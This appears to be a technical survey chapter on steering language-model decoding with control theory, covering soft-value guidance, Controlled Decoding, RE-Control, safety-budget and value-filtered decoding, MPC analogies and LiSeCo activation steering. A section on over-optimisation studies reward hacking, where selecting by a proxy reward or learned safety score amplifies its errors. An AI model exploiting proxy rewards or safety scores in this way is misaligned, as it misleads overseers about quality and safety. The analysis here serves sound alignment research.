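Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward, treat decoding as a Markov decision process. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), the state s is the text so far, the action y is the next token, and the transition appends y to s. Usually, only a complete text earns a reward r, which often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

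A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The base model is one policy, p(y|s), and the controller replaces it with another, q(y|s). Appending a token has exactly one result, whereas a robot's controller has to estimate how the world will respond to an action.

### The exact rule

The controller should maximise

λ·E[r] − KL(q‖p),

where the KL divergence compares distributions over whole texts and λ has the same meaning as in diffusion guidance. This divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at the individual tokens, so we can solve the problem backwards from the end. For a finished text, set h(s) = exp(λr). For an unfinished text s, suppose we already know that log h(s,y) is the best score attainable after each next token y. The controller then chooses q(y|s) to maximise

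Σ q(y|s)·[ log h(s,y) − log( q(y|s)/p(y|s) ) ].

With Z = Σ p(y|s)·h(s,y), this sum equals log Z minus the KL divergence of q(y|s) from p(y|s)·h(s,y)/Z. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best choice is

q*(y|s) = p(y|s)·h(s,y)/h(s), with h(s) = Z.

Thus h(s) is the average of h over the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Repeating the averaging to the end of the text gives h(s) = E[exp(λr) | s], where the expectation is over completions sampled from the base model. This is Doob's h-transform again, with tokens in place of denoising steps. The quantity (log h)/λ is called the soft value, so the rule multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × soft value).

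The intermediate h factors cancel over a complete text, leaving q*(text) = p(text)·exp(λr)/h(prompt). Every run starts from the same prompt, so there is no equivalent of the problem that random starting noise causes in diffusion.

Computing h exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with the remaining length. Rejection sampling avoids h by drawing complete texts from the base model and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(λr). This method is exact, but Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that it can be slow. Even if steering at most doubles the probability of any single token, a text of 50 tokens can become 2^50 times as likely, and the expected number of attempts grows with that ratio.

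### Controlled Decoding

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a prefix scorer, a second network V(s) that predicts the final reward from an unfinished text, and trains it in two ways.

CD-FUDGE is named after FUDGE, a 2021 method by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein. The base model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer V learns by least squares to predict the final reward from every prefix. The reward from a single response is a noisy label, but least squares averages out the noise, so V approaches the mean reward over the base model's continuations.

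CD-Q relies on the Bellman identity, which means that the mean reward from a prefix equals the average of the mean rewards after one more token. Training computes that average from the scorer's current estimates and moves V(s) towards it, using the actual reward only at the end of a text. This method can learn from responses that the base model didn't write, as long as the base model's probabilities are available. Its labels contain less sampling noise but include the scorer's own errors.

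Token-wise control multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV(s,y)), which is equivalent to adding λV to the logits. Block-wise control draws K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest V, and continues from there. It resembles best-of-K, which keeps the best of K complete responses, but it selects after every block. For best-of-K, the KL divergence from the base model is at most log K − (K−1)/K, and block-wise control has the same limit per block. Three blocks with K = 6 therefore have a combined limit of about 2.9, about the same as for best-of-50.

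The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was response length, block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50 at a similar KL divergence. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise control improved little on the baselines. Block-wise control improved on them substantially but did not match best-of-K. The scorers may explain the shortfall, since they picked the preferred response in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. A scorer trained for one base model also worked on two others without retraining, which is surprising because V is defined as an average over one particular model's continuations.

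### Mean reward and soft value

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their token-wise rule is optimal, but for a different objective from the one above. Their objective balances the mean reward, assuming the base model writes the rest of the response, against the KL divergence at the current token alone. They acknowledge that this is more restrictive than an objective for whole responses. The exact rule uses E[exp(λr)], so averaging the reward before exponentiating causes the same kind of error as in weighted classifier guidance.

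Suppose tokens a and b are equally likely. After a, the reward is always 0.5. After b, it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, depending on one more token. Both means are 0.5, so the mean-value rule leaves the choice at 50/50. With λ = 2, h(a) = e ≈ 2.72 and h(b) = (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so the exact rule chooses b about 61% of the time. The probability of b rises because the controller can still act after b, where it raises the chance of the good ending from 50% to 88%. The mean-value rule misses this because it averages the reward over unsteered continuations. The loss is small here, since λE[r] − KL is 1.22 for the mean-value rule and 1.24 for the exact one, compared with 1.00 for the base model.

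The loss can be much larger. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches. The first always earns 0.1. On the second, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 0.05. As λ grows, the mean-value rule increasingly favors the first branch and its reward approaches 0.1, while the exact rule increasingly favors the path through the second branch that leads to a reward of 1.

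The Q♯ method learns the whole distribution of final rewards, from which it can compute h for any λ. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3 8B solved 69.1% alone, 77.8% with mean-value guidance and 78.4% with Q♯. The KL divergence was 6.39 with mean-value guidance and 2.65 with Q♯. On MATH, a harder set, the corresponding scores for Llama 3.1 8B were 43.9%, 45.3% and 46.7%, and the KL divergence was 26.8 with mean-value guidance and 8.69 with Q♯. Q♯ therefore improved accuracy modestly over mean-value guidance while drifting much less from the original model.

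The form of the two rules helps to explain this. Answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, so each token has some probability P of leading to a right answer. The mean-value rule weights the token by exp(λP), and the exact rule weights it by 1 − P + P·exp(λ). At λ = 10, the setting for Q♯, the mean-value rule favours a token with P = 0.9 over one with P = 0.5 by a factor of 55, while the exact rule favours it by a factor of only 1.8. The exact rule separates unpromising tokens more strongly, favouring one with P = 0.01 over one with P = 0.001 by a factor of 9.6, compared with 1.1 for the mean-value rule. Much of the divergence under mean-value guidance therefore comes from choosing between tokens that would probably have succeeded anyway.

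Mean values have the practical advantage of being additive, which soft values generally are not. A user who wants helpful answers of unchanged length can therefore combine two scorers with any weights, without retraining, as Mudgal and colleagues did.

### RE-Control

Scoring every candidate token is slow, and in practice, according to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), decoders score only the k tokens that the base model ranks highest. RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024), scores no candidates at all. Its state includes the last layer's output vector o, from which a matrix W produces the logits. A network of two or three layers learns to predict the final reward from o, again with the base model writing the rest. During generation, the controller starts with u = 0 and repeats

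u ← u + α·∇V(o + u)

a few times, then samples the next token from softmax(W(o + u)). A small step size α and a limited number of steps keep u small. Unlike a fixed steering vector, u depends on the current state, so this is closed-loop control.

GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. HH-RLHF and SHP are human preference datasets. The times are for the whole test run.

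| Method | Vicuna 7B on HH-RLHF | Time (hours) | Llama 3 8B on SHP | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.6% | 0.60 | 56.3% | 0.13 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3% | 0.65 | 57.0% | 0.15 |
| Prompting | 66.0% | 0.69 | 59.6% | 0.13 |
| Controlled Decoding | 74.6% | 32.13 | 64.0% | 12.16 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 0.85 | 71.0% | 0.21 |
| RE-Control with prompting | 80.3% | 0.93 | 77.0% | 0.24 |

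The HH-RLHF comparison used 300 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of two to three points, and the one-point lead over Controlled Decoding is too small to show a real difference. The difference in speed is much clearer. The lead over the fixed vector is some evidence that feedback helps, although that baseline also used a simpler model of the reward, fitted only to activations at the end of the prompt. Training the value function also requires many prompts, which *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) puts at 349,000 for SHP.

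The version of RE-Control that Kong and colleagues tested adds u only after the last layer, where all it does is add Wu to the logits of the next token. It is therefore another way of reweighting tokens, using a gradient instead of candidate scores. This casts doubt on their suggestion that RE-Control does well because changing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities. The gradient step is a heuristic, because V was trained on activations from real texts, and o + u may not be an activation that any real text produces.

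### Errors in the learned value

Small errors can accumulate over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a reward that forbids c. The exact rule uses a and b equally often. If the learned h is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a, each letter is an a with probability 0.524. The total variation distance from the correct distribution (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is then about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. In their second example, the learned value lags one token behind, so all candidates for the next token get the same value and the controller has no effect.

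Errors don't accumulate in this way if the learned h is consistent, meaning that its value for every text equals its average value over the possible next tokens. The factors then cancel along the text as they do for the true h, and only the error at the end remains. An implicit value model is always consistent because it takes its values from the ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to the original model's. Consistent values can still be wrong, and in *Merge and Guide* (2025), scorers trained directly on rewards often did better than implicit ones. For humour, the fine-tuned model's training had been unstable, and the model's flaws carried over into the guidance.

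Another remedy is to let the decoder erase tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a sampler that moves at random through the tree of partial texts. From a partial text s, it adds a token y with weight p(y|s)·h(s,y) or deletes the last token with weight h(s), where h is the learned function. If the learned h is within a constant factor of the true h everywhere and the final reward is exact, the distribution of completed texts converges to the exact tilted distribution. The expected number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the length, or the square with a modified walk. Under a weaker assumption about average errors in h, the proof guarantees only that VGB doesn't make typical good responses far too rare. In a test with a small Qwen model writing test cases for Python code, the error in the distribution of lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 with ordinary token-wise sampling.

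Steering also produces texts that the base model seldom generates, and a scorer trained on the base model's texts may misjudge them. Zhou and colleagues therefore collect more training data with the guided model. They prove that Q♯ approaches the optimal policy as the data accumulate, provided the network can represent the true reward distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, a factor in their bound can reach exp(λ), which is about 22,000 at λ = 10.

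*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much errors in the value function can distort the choice of a single token. If each estimated value is within η of the true value, exponential weighting produces a next-token distribution within total variation distance tanh(λη/2) of the intended one. With λ = 10 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.46. The paper proposes using a threshold c instead. Let V be the probability that the base model will finish the text safely. The decoder removes every token that leads to a value of V below c and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, so an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

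With exact values, any positive threshold c excludes every unsafe finished text, because a finished text has value 0 or 1. A text with value at least c also always has a permitted next token, because its value is the average of its successors' values. Einbinder and colleagues also bound the share of safe responses that the filter would interrupt. If the base model is safe 95% of the time on every prompt, the bound is 5.3% for c = 0.5 and 1.3% for c = 0.2. When a network estimates V, calibration on held-out safe responses restores the limit on interruptions, but it cannot show that the finished text is safe.

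### Over-optimising the reward

Even an exact value function optimises only the reward it was given, and a reward model is a proxy for what people want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as best-of-n and similar methods select more strongly by a proxy, the mean true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Hacking occurs when the true reward rises first and then falls. The paper calls its theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows the true reward to improve steadily.

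In one experiment, the proxy was correct for 95% of responses and misleading for the 5% it rated highest. With 50 samples, there is a 92% chance of drawing at least one misleading response, in which case best-of-n always picks one. Choosing a response at random with weights exp(λ × proxy), at a tuned λ, gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Tuning λ requires some responses with known true scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases the shortfall from the best policy grows at least in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the reward model's error and N is the number of samples.

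Token-level steering has the same problem. In RE-Control, increasing the step size first raised the reward and then lowered it, while the diversity and coherence of the text fell almost to zero. With the Falcon 7B model, Controlled Decoding reached a mean reward of 4.40 against RE-Control's 3.51, but its answers won less often in GPT-4 evaluations (49.6% against 58.0%). A safety constraint doesn't necessarily help, because it is usually a learned score as well. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies how selecting for reward can amplify that score's mistakes.

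Capping the reward is one defence against reward hacking. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, found that it reduced hacking in ARGS, a decoder that adds reward scores to token probabilities. A cap also limits drift from the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the exact rule makes no response more than exp(λB) times as likely as under the base model, and the KL divergence is at most λB. For token-wise weighting with estimated values in the same range, the divergence is at most λB at each token, and so at most TλB over T tokens. This limit depends only on the range of the estimates, so it holds however inaccurate they are. A cap can still allow large changes, since at λB = 10 even the exact rule could make a rare response about 22,000 times as likely.

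Staying close to the base model also preserves its faults. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, while the user assigns them rewards of 1 and 2, respectively. At λ = 1, the exact rule still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 lowers this to 31% but increases the divergence from the base model.

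## Looking ahead: what decoding shares with model predictive control

A value function summarizes a text's possible continuations in one number, and it has to be trained first. A decoder can instead generate several continuations, score them and keep the best. This is close to model predictive control (MPC), a standard method for controlling chemical plants and robots. MPC can guarantee safety and stability, but only under conditions that most decoders don't meet.

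### How MPC plans

An MPC controller measures the current state, uses a model f of the system to find the best sequence of N inputs, applies only the first input, and then plans again from the new state. In the standard form that *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) sets out, it minimises

Σ ℓ(s_i, u_i) + ℓ_f(s_N), summed over i = 0, …, N−1,

where s_(i+1) = f(s_i, u_i), every state and input must be allowed, and the last state s_N must lie in a chosen terminal set. Here ℓ is the cost of one step, and the terminal cost ℓ_f stands for everything that happens after the plan ends.

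Without the terminal set, a short plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a crash. Suppose a car is 11 metres from a wall, moving at 6 metres per second. Each second the controller can change the speed by up to 2 metres per second, and the car then travels for one second at the new speed. A controller that looks two seconds ahead may choose speeds of 6 and then 4, which leaves the car 1 metre from the wall. After the first second, however, the car is 5 metres away at 6 metres per second, and no safe plan is left because full braking takes 6 metres.

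### The two conditions behind the guarantees

Recursive feasibility means that if an allowed plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. According to *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a terminal set guarantees this if it is control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set some allowed input keeps the system inside it. For the car, the states with enough room to brake form such a set. The plan above ends with the car moving at 4 metres per second with 1 metre left, but it needs 2 metres to stop, so the terminal condition rules the plan out.

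The proof builds the next plan from the current one by dropping the step already taken, keeping the rest, and adding one step that stays in the terminal set. This works when the model predicts the system exactly. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that, for a deterministic system, the unused steps are also a backup that the controller can follow without replanning until the state reaches the terminal set. The set shouldn't be too small. If the car had to be standing still after two seconds, no plan would exist when it was travelling at 6 metres per second.

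Stability needs a condition on the terminal cost. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) states it for a terminal controller k, which takes the state s to s′:

ℓ(s, k(s)) ≤ ℓ_f(s) − ℓ_f(s′).

The extra step at the end of the next plan then adds no more step cost than it removes in terminal cost. If J is the cost of the best plan, then J(s_(t+1)) ≤ J(s_t) − ℓ(s_t, u_t), so J falls at every step until the step cost reaches zero. If only the target state has zero cost, the system settles there.

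Both arguments need the terminal set itself, but engineers often have only a learned approximation. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that an approximate set is generally not invariant. Engineers commonly replace the terminal constraint with a large penalty so that the optimiser always returns a plan, but they then lose the guarantee because the state can leave the set.

### Candidate continuations as plans

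Text generation suits MPC in some ways. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* that the dynamics don't have to be learned and that the language model can propose the plans. The cost is the negative of a reward model's score.

An exact simulator also removes the usual reason for replanning, which is to correct a system, such as a car, that has drifted from its predicted path. A decoder that selects a continuation gets exactly that text. Within a single reply, replanning helps only because the decoder can search again from a better starting point. In a conversation or a task with tools, replanning also corrects for disturbances from other people and programs.

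Best-of-N plans the whole response and never replans. The block-wise control of Mudgal and colleagues plans one block, carries out the whole block, then plans again, using the learned value V as the terminal cost. Beam search with rewards also works in blocks, but it delays the final choice by keeping several partial texts.

*Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) studies rollout, a method that looks for a probable text rather than a highly rewarded one. Rollout completes the text from each candidate token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It keeps the candidate whose completed text is most probable, then repeats the comparison at the next position. Li and Bertsekas prove that the result is never less probable than the greedy text, because the greedy choice is always among the candidates.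 This guarantee fails if the lookahead stops after a fixed number of tokens, although they describe the known counterexamples as artificial. In their test with a GPT model of 124 million parameters, both the full and the shortened lookahead beat greedy decoding from all 20 starting texts. They caution that a more probable text isn't necessarily a better one.

*Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Predictive-Decoding, which follows MPC more closely. The method samples several plans, each a few reasoning steps or actions long, and picks one at random, with weights that favour plans to which the model assigns higher probability. It keeps only the first step of that plan, then repeats the process.

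| Method | Length of each plan | Kept before replanning | Plan judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Whole response | Everything | Reward model |
| Block-wise control | One block | The whole block | Learned value |
| Beam search with rewards | One block | Several partial texts | Reward or learned value |
| Rollout | Rest of the text | One token | Probability under the model |
| Predictive-Decoding | A few steps | One step | Probability or reward model |

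The table also indicates how much computation each method takes. A decoder that samples K plans of H tokens and keeps M tokens generates roughly K·H/M tokens for each token of output. This ratio is N for best-of-N, but it grows quickly when the decoder discards most of each plan. Li and Bertsekas calculate that looking 10 tokens ahead for 10 candidates takes 101 times the computation of greedy decoding.

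On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Predictive-Decoding raised Llama 3 8B from 71.3% to 78.5% with 21.5 times the computation. Ordinary beam search reached 78.4% with 64 times the computation. When both methods used a reward model, Predictive-Decoding scored 87.9% and ranking complete solutions scored 85.9%, but Predictive-Decoding used about four times as much computation. Replanning therefore added little on short problems with a good reward model. The gain was much larger on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which early mistakes are hard to undo, where Llama 3.1 70B rose from 19.4% to 44.0% with 52 times the computation. Results on code were mixed, and one model's first-attempt score on a set of basic Python problems fell from 38.6% to 34.0%.

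### Textual Model Predictive Control

Token-by-token control has to assign credit over hundreds of decisions, and rewriting a whole answer means searching an enormous space. Wang and colleagues try to avoid both difficulties by finding good pieces in text the model has already generated and building on them.

The model first writes a complete response. The program divides it into segments, scores each one, and stores those above a threshold in a small buffer as subgoals. When the buffer is full, better segments replace worse ones. The model then receives the original request with some of the stored segments and writes three new complete responses, each under a different instruction, such as "concise" or "detailed". The program scores these and updates the buffer. After three rounds, it returns the best of the ten responses.

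The subgoal depends on the task. In translation, it is a well-translated passage matched to its source sentences. In one example, the buffer held good translations of the first and third sentences of a Chinese passage, and the next round kept their quality while fixing the second. For long answers to questions, a subgoal is a highly rated group of sentences. For programming, which uses five rounds, it is a program that passes at least one test.

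The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. For translations of Chinese literature, an automatic metric gave these scores (higher is better):

| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO (revision after written critiques) | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| Rewriting each sentence separately | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
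| Fine-tuning on preferred translations | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| Textual MPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

Textual MPC did better than best-of-60 with a sixth as many responses. But much of its gain over the base model doesn't depend on subgoals, since rewriting each sentence separately came within two points of it in every language. Best-of-60 scored below the base model in Russian and German, which suggests that the reward model was unreliable in those languages.

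GPT-4 preferred Textual MPC's long answers to those from best-of-20 and from a model trained on the same preference data. Textual MPC also solved 61% of 500 basic Python problems, compared with 48% for TPO after four rounds, but the same tests guided the search and determined the score. Textual MPC took 108 seconds to produce a long answer, compared with 8 for the base model and 40 for RE-Control.

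The method is less like MPC than its name suggests. An MPC controller applies the first input of its plan, then plans again from the resulting state. This method starts every round from the original prompt, and the model can change any stored segment. Recursive feasibility does not apply because the method commits to nothing before the end. Its only guarantee is that the reward model scores the returned response at least as high as the first draft, since the draft is among the ten candidates. This guarantee resembles the one for rollout more than either guarantee of MPC.

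### InferenceGuard and its safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, add an explicit safety constraint. A cost model assigns each token a cost c(t) ≥ 0, and a response is safe if its total cost stays within a budget d. The controller's state includes both the text and a number z that tracks the remaining budget:

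z(t+1) = (z(t) − c(t))/γ, with z(0) = d.

The discount factor γ was 0.999 in the experiments, so z is nearly the budget minus the costs so far. Once z reaches zero, the controller's task cost becomes infinite. This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary minimisation, and the controller can take fewer risks when little budget remains.

The safety theorem states that if an optimal policy with finite expected cost exists, it stays within the budget with probability one. If over-budget responses had any positive probability, their infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite.

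A second theorem covers controllers that work from the model's activations instead of the text. It assumes that the activations determine the costs and transitions, that the costs are bounded, non-negative and lower semi-continuous (a cost cannot jump above the costs at nearby points), and that transition probabilities vary continuously. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists for every finite penalty n, and its value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows.

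Because appending a token has only one result, the safety theorem reduces to the claim that the optimal policy produces a response within the budget whenever one exists. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding such a response.

InferenceGuard searches in blocks of 32 tokens. It samples 128 continuations, gives the penalty n to those over budget, and keeps the best 32. An optional critic with 0.7 billion parameters predicts whether a partial response will end within budget and what its final task cost will be. If no continuation qualifies, the program samples again and bars the tokens that failed attempts used at the same positions. On the last retry, it keeps the continuations even if all of them are unsafe. As with the softened constraint from robotics, the search always returns something, so it cannot guarantee that the result is safe.

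Ji and colleagues tested two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts for safety research. Alpaca-7B has no safety training, but Beaver-7B-v3 does. The best-of-N and beam search rows use the same budget rule and show results for the largest search tested.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Seconds per response | Beaver: within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 1.1 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
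| Best-of-N | 65.7% | 145 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beam search | 61.8% | 82 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

Tracking each response's budget worked better than penalising cost in general. On Alpaca, only 52% of the responses from best-of-500 with an ordinary cost penalty stayed within budget, even though their average cost was lower than InferenceGuard's.

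These percentages depend on the cost model, which both guided the search and scored the results. A harmful response that this model rates as harmless counts as safe, and so does nonsense. ARGS reached 98.4% on Beaver when the cost model steered it, but its sample answers were barely grammatical. The cost model's average scores were also often negative, so its output satisfies the theorem's assumption only if the program sets negative costs to zero. Even with no failures on the 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 1,100 at the 95% confidence level.

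Success also depends on the search. Best-of-500 with the budget rule can fail only when none of the 500 responses qualifies, which happened for about a third of the Alpaca prompts. Safe responses to those prompts surely exist, since a plain refusal would presumably qualify, but the base model very rarely writes one.

### Refusal as a terminal set

A standard refusal could provide the terminal safe set that InferenceGuard, best-of-N, Predictive-Decoding and Textual MPC lack. The decoder would accept a new block only if the refusal still fit within the remaining budget afterwards, which it can check by appending the refusal and running the cost model. If no block qualified, it would append the refusal and stop. A finished text incurs no further cost, so the finished texts and the partial texts that leave room for a refusal together form a control-invariant set. Provided a refusal fits the budget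 at the start, the reply stays within budget however poor the search is.

Value-filtered decoding comes closest to model predictive control. With exact values, it always has a permitted token to choose, a property control theorists call recursive feasibility. In practice, it samples only a few tokens and uses a learned value function, so it sometimes finds no permitted token and needs a fallback. Einbinder and colleagues report that this rarely happened, except on one dataset at the most aggressive setting.

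The second guarantee of MPC has no clear counterpart in decoding. Most reward models score only the finished text, so no cost has to fall with each token, and a reply has no target state to settle into.

Refusal works in chat because ending the text ends the process, but when an agent acts in the world, the process continues after it refuses. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to act can cause the crash. In the earlier example, a car 11 metres from the wall and moving at 6 metres per second is safe only if the controller brakes at once. Doing nothing keeps the speed at 6 metres per second, which takes the car out of the safe set. The same problem occurs in software, for example when an agent stops after withdrawing money from one account but before paying it into another.

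An agent's terminal set therefore has to consist of states from which a known action keeps it safe. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a braking manoeuvre that engineers verify in advance for every state in which the robot may operate. It also requires designers to report how often the robot falls back on this manoeuvre, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. Few digital tasks come with such a manoeuvre. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, train models to carry out a safe fallback when acting would be unreliable, but training a model to fall back does not verify that it will. Recovery policies, which a later section describes, are trained to take the right action in each dangerous state.

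## Activation steering as feedback: thresholds and PID controllers

Searching over continuations multiplies the computation needed for each reply, while correcting the activations within a single pass through the network adds very little. But a fixed steering vector is open loop, so it applies the same correction for toxicity to a polite reply and an abusive one, which may be too much for the polite reply and too little for the abusive one. Researchers have borrowed two standard remedies from control engineering, a threshold below which the controller does nothing and a term that accumulates past errors.

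### LiSeCo: correcting only the excess

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, introduced a method called Linear Semantic Control, or LiSeCo. A linear probe at each layer turns the activation h into a reading ζ = W·h + b, for example of how toxic the text is. The designer sets a limit ζ_max, and the controller adds the shortest vector that brings the reading down to it:

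u = (ζ_max − ζ)·W/‖W‖² if ζ > ζ_max, and u = 0 otherwise.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with W = (3, 4), b = 0 and a limit of 5. The activation (2, 1) has a reading of 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Since ‖W‖² = 25, the correction is (5 − 10)·(3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), a vector of length 1. It moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2), where the reading is 5. No shorter correction would bring the reading down to 5, because movement at right angles to W adds length without changing the reading.

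The next table compares LiSeCo with a steering vector fixed at (−0.6, −0.8), which is right for the activation (2, 1) only.

| Activation | Original reading | Reading with fixed vector | Reading with LiSeCo | Length of LiSeCo's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 4 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The fixed vector lowers every reading by 5, so it disturbs an activation that was already acceptable and leaves the worst one far above the limit.

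Cheng and colleagues started from the harder problem of finding the smallest total correction over all layers, given that each correction changes the layers after it. Solving that problem would mean working backwards through the network for every token, with no guarantee of finding the best answer. They therefore solve each layer separately, which gives the formula above but may make the corrections larger than necessary, since the correction at layer 10, for example, is calculated without considering how layers 11 and 12 will change its effect.

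### What "in probability" means

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the designer allows a toxicity probability of p, LiSeCo's correction keeps the probe's estimate at or below p at every steered layer, for every prompt. With p = 0.01, for instance, the probe's log-odds of toxicity must not exceed log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. They describe LiSeCo as guaranteed, in probability, to steer the output into the allowed region, but this probability is the probe's estimate, and the theorem does not limit how often the finished text is toxic.

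A lemma in the 2026 version of the paper shows that controlling the activations also controls the text if the probe's value equals the score the text would receive after the activation passed through the remaining layers. This must hold at every point in activation space, including points that only steering can reach. A linear probe is very unlikely to satisfy this exactly because the remaining layers are strongly nonlinear, and Cheng and colleagues accept that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. Another limitation is that they trained the toxicity probes on the last token of complete comments, while the controller applies them to unfinished text.

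The first experiments used Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified 86 to 90% of held-out comments correctly. Each model continued prompts by up to 50 tokens, and a separate classifier scored the results for toxicity. Among continuations that would have been toxic without steering (25 to 37 per model), a lower p produced fewer toxic texts, and at p = 0.01 Llama matched its instruction-tuned version. But the share of toxic texts stayed below p only for Mistral. The probes' scores also correlated most strongly with the separate classifier's for Mistral (0.38, compared with 0.20 for Llama and a statistically insignificant 0.06 for Pythia). The theorem holds for all three models, so the difference must come from how well each probe measures toxicity. LiSeCo increased the time per token by 8 to 17%.

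The 2026 version adds a lower limit, so the controller can hold a reading within a range, and tests two more tasks: reducing negative sentiment and switching from English to Spanish. The controller kept the probe readings in the chosen range for every model and task. Tighter limits steadily reduced the share of negative and toxic texts, although even the tightest did not eliminate them. Sentiment responded over a wider range than toxicity, and the steered text remained about as fluent as ordinary output. Texts that were already acceptable changed little, as expected from a controller that acts only above a threshold.

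In the Spanish task, steering weakened when the prompts differed from the probe's training data. On text similar to that data, an outside classifier gave Gemma 2 2B's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. This fell to 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on computer code, often because the model switched to French or Portuguese. Llama 3 8B's average fell only from 0.99 to 0.89 on code. LiSeCo also worked less well once a text already had the unwanted property, so Cheng and colleagues recommend it more for prevention than for recovery.

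### The same rule on a robot

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided rule to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one hardware test, the robot had to pick up a full coffee mug by the handle, because gripping the rim put a finger in the coffee. It chose the handle in 14% of trials without steering, 46% with a better prompt, 38% with an earlier method that overwrites activations, and 74% with the controller. In another test, the robot had to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender. In 50 trials, the controller raised the share of correct choices from 52% to 100%.

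Fifty trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the probe's reading but not safety. They also found that clipping the robot's commanded movements worked well for limiting how high it lifted an object. Steering is therefore most useful for properties that are hard to specify as limits on motion, such as which object to pick up.

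### Why past errors matter

LiSeCo removes the excess it measures at one layer and keeps no record of earlier layers. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a feedback rule widely used in industry, also uses past errors. Its control input is the sum of three terms, which are proportional to the current error, the sum of past errors (the integral) and the latest change in the error (the derivative).

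A single number x, the distance from the target, is enough to show why the sum helps. Suppose a controller removes a fraction K of the error at each step while a constant disturbance d pushes the other way:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k) + d.

With d = 0.2 and K = 0.5, the error settles at 0.4, where the controller removes 0.2 per step and the disturbance adds 0.2 back. A proportional controller acts only on an error, so some error must remain to offset a constant disturbance. The thermostat in the opening section settled at 18.3 degrees instead of 20 for the same reason. Raising K to 1 halves the remaining error, but beyond K = 1 the system oscillates, and beyond K = 2 the oscillations grow.

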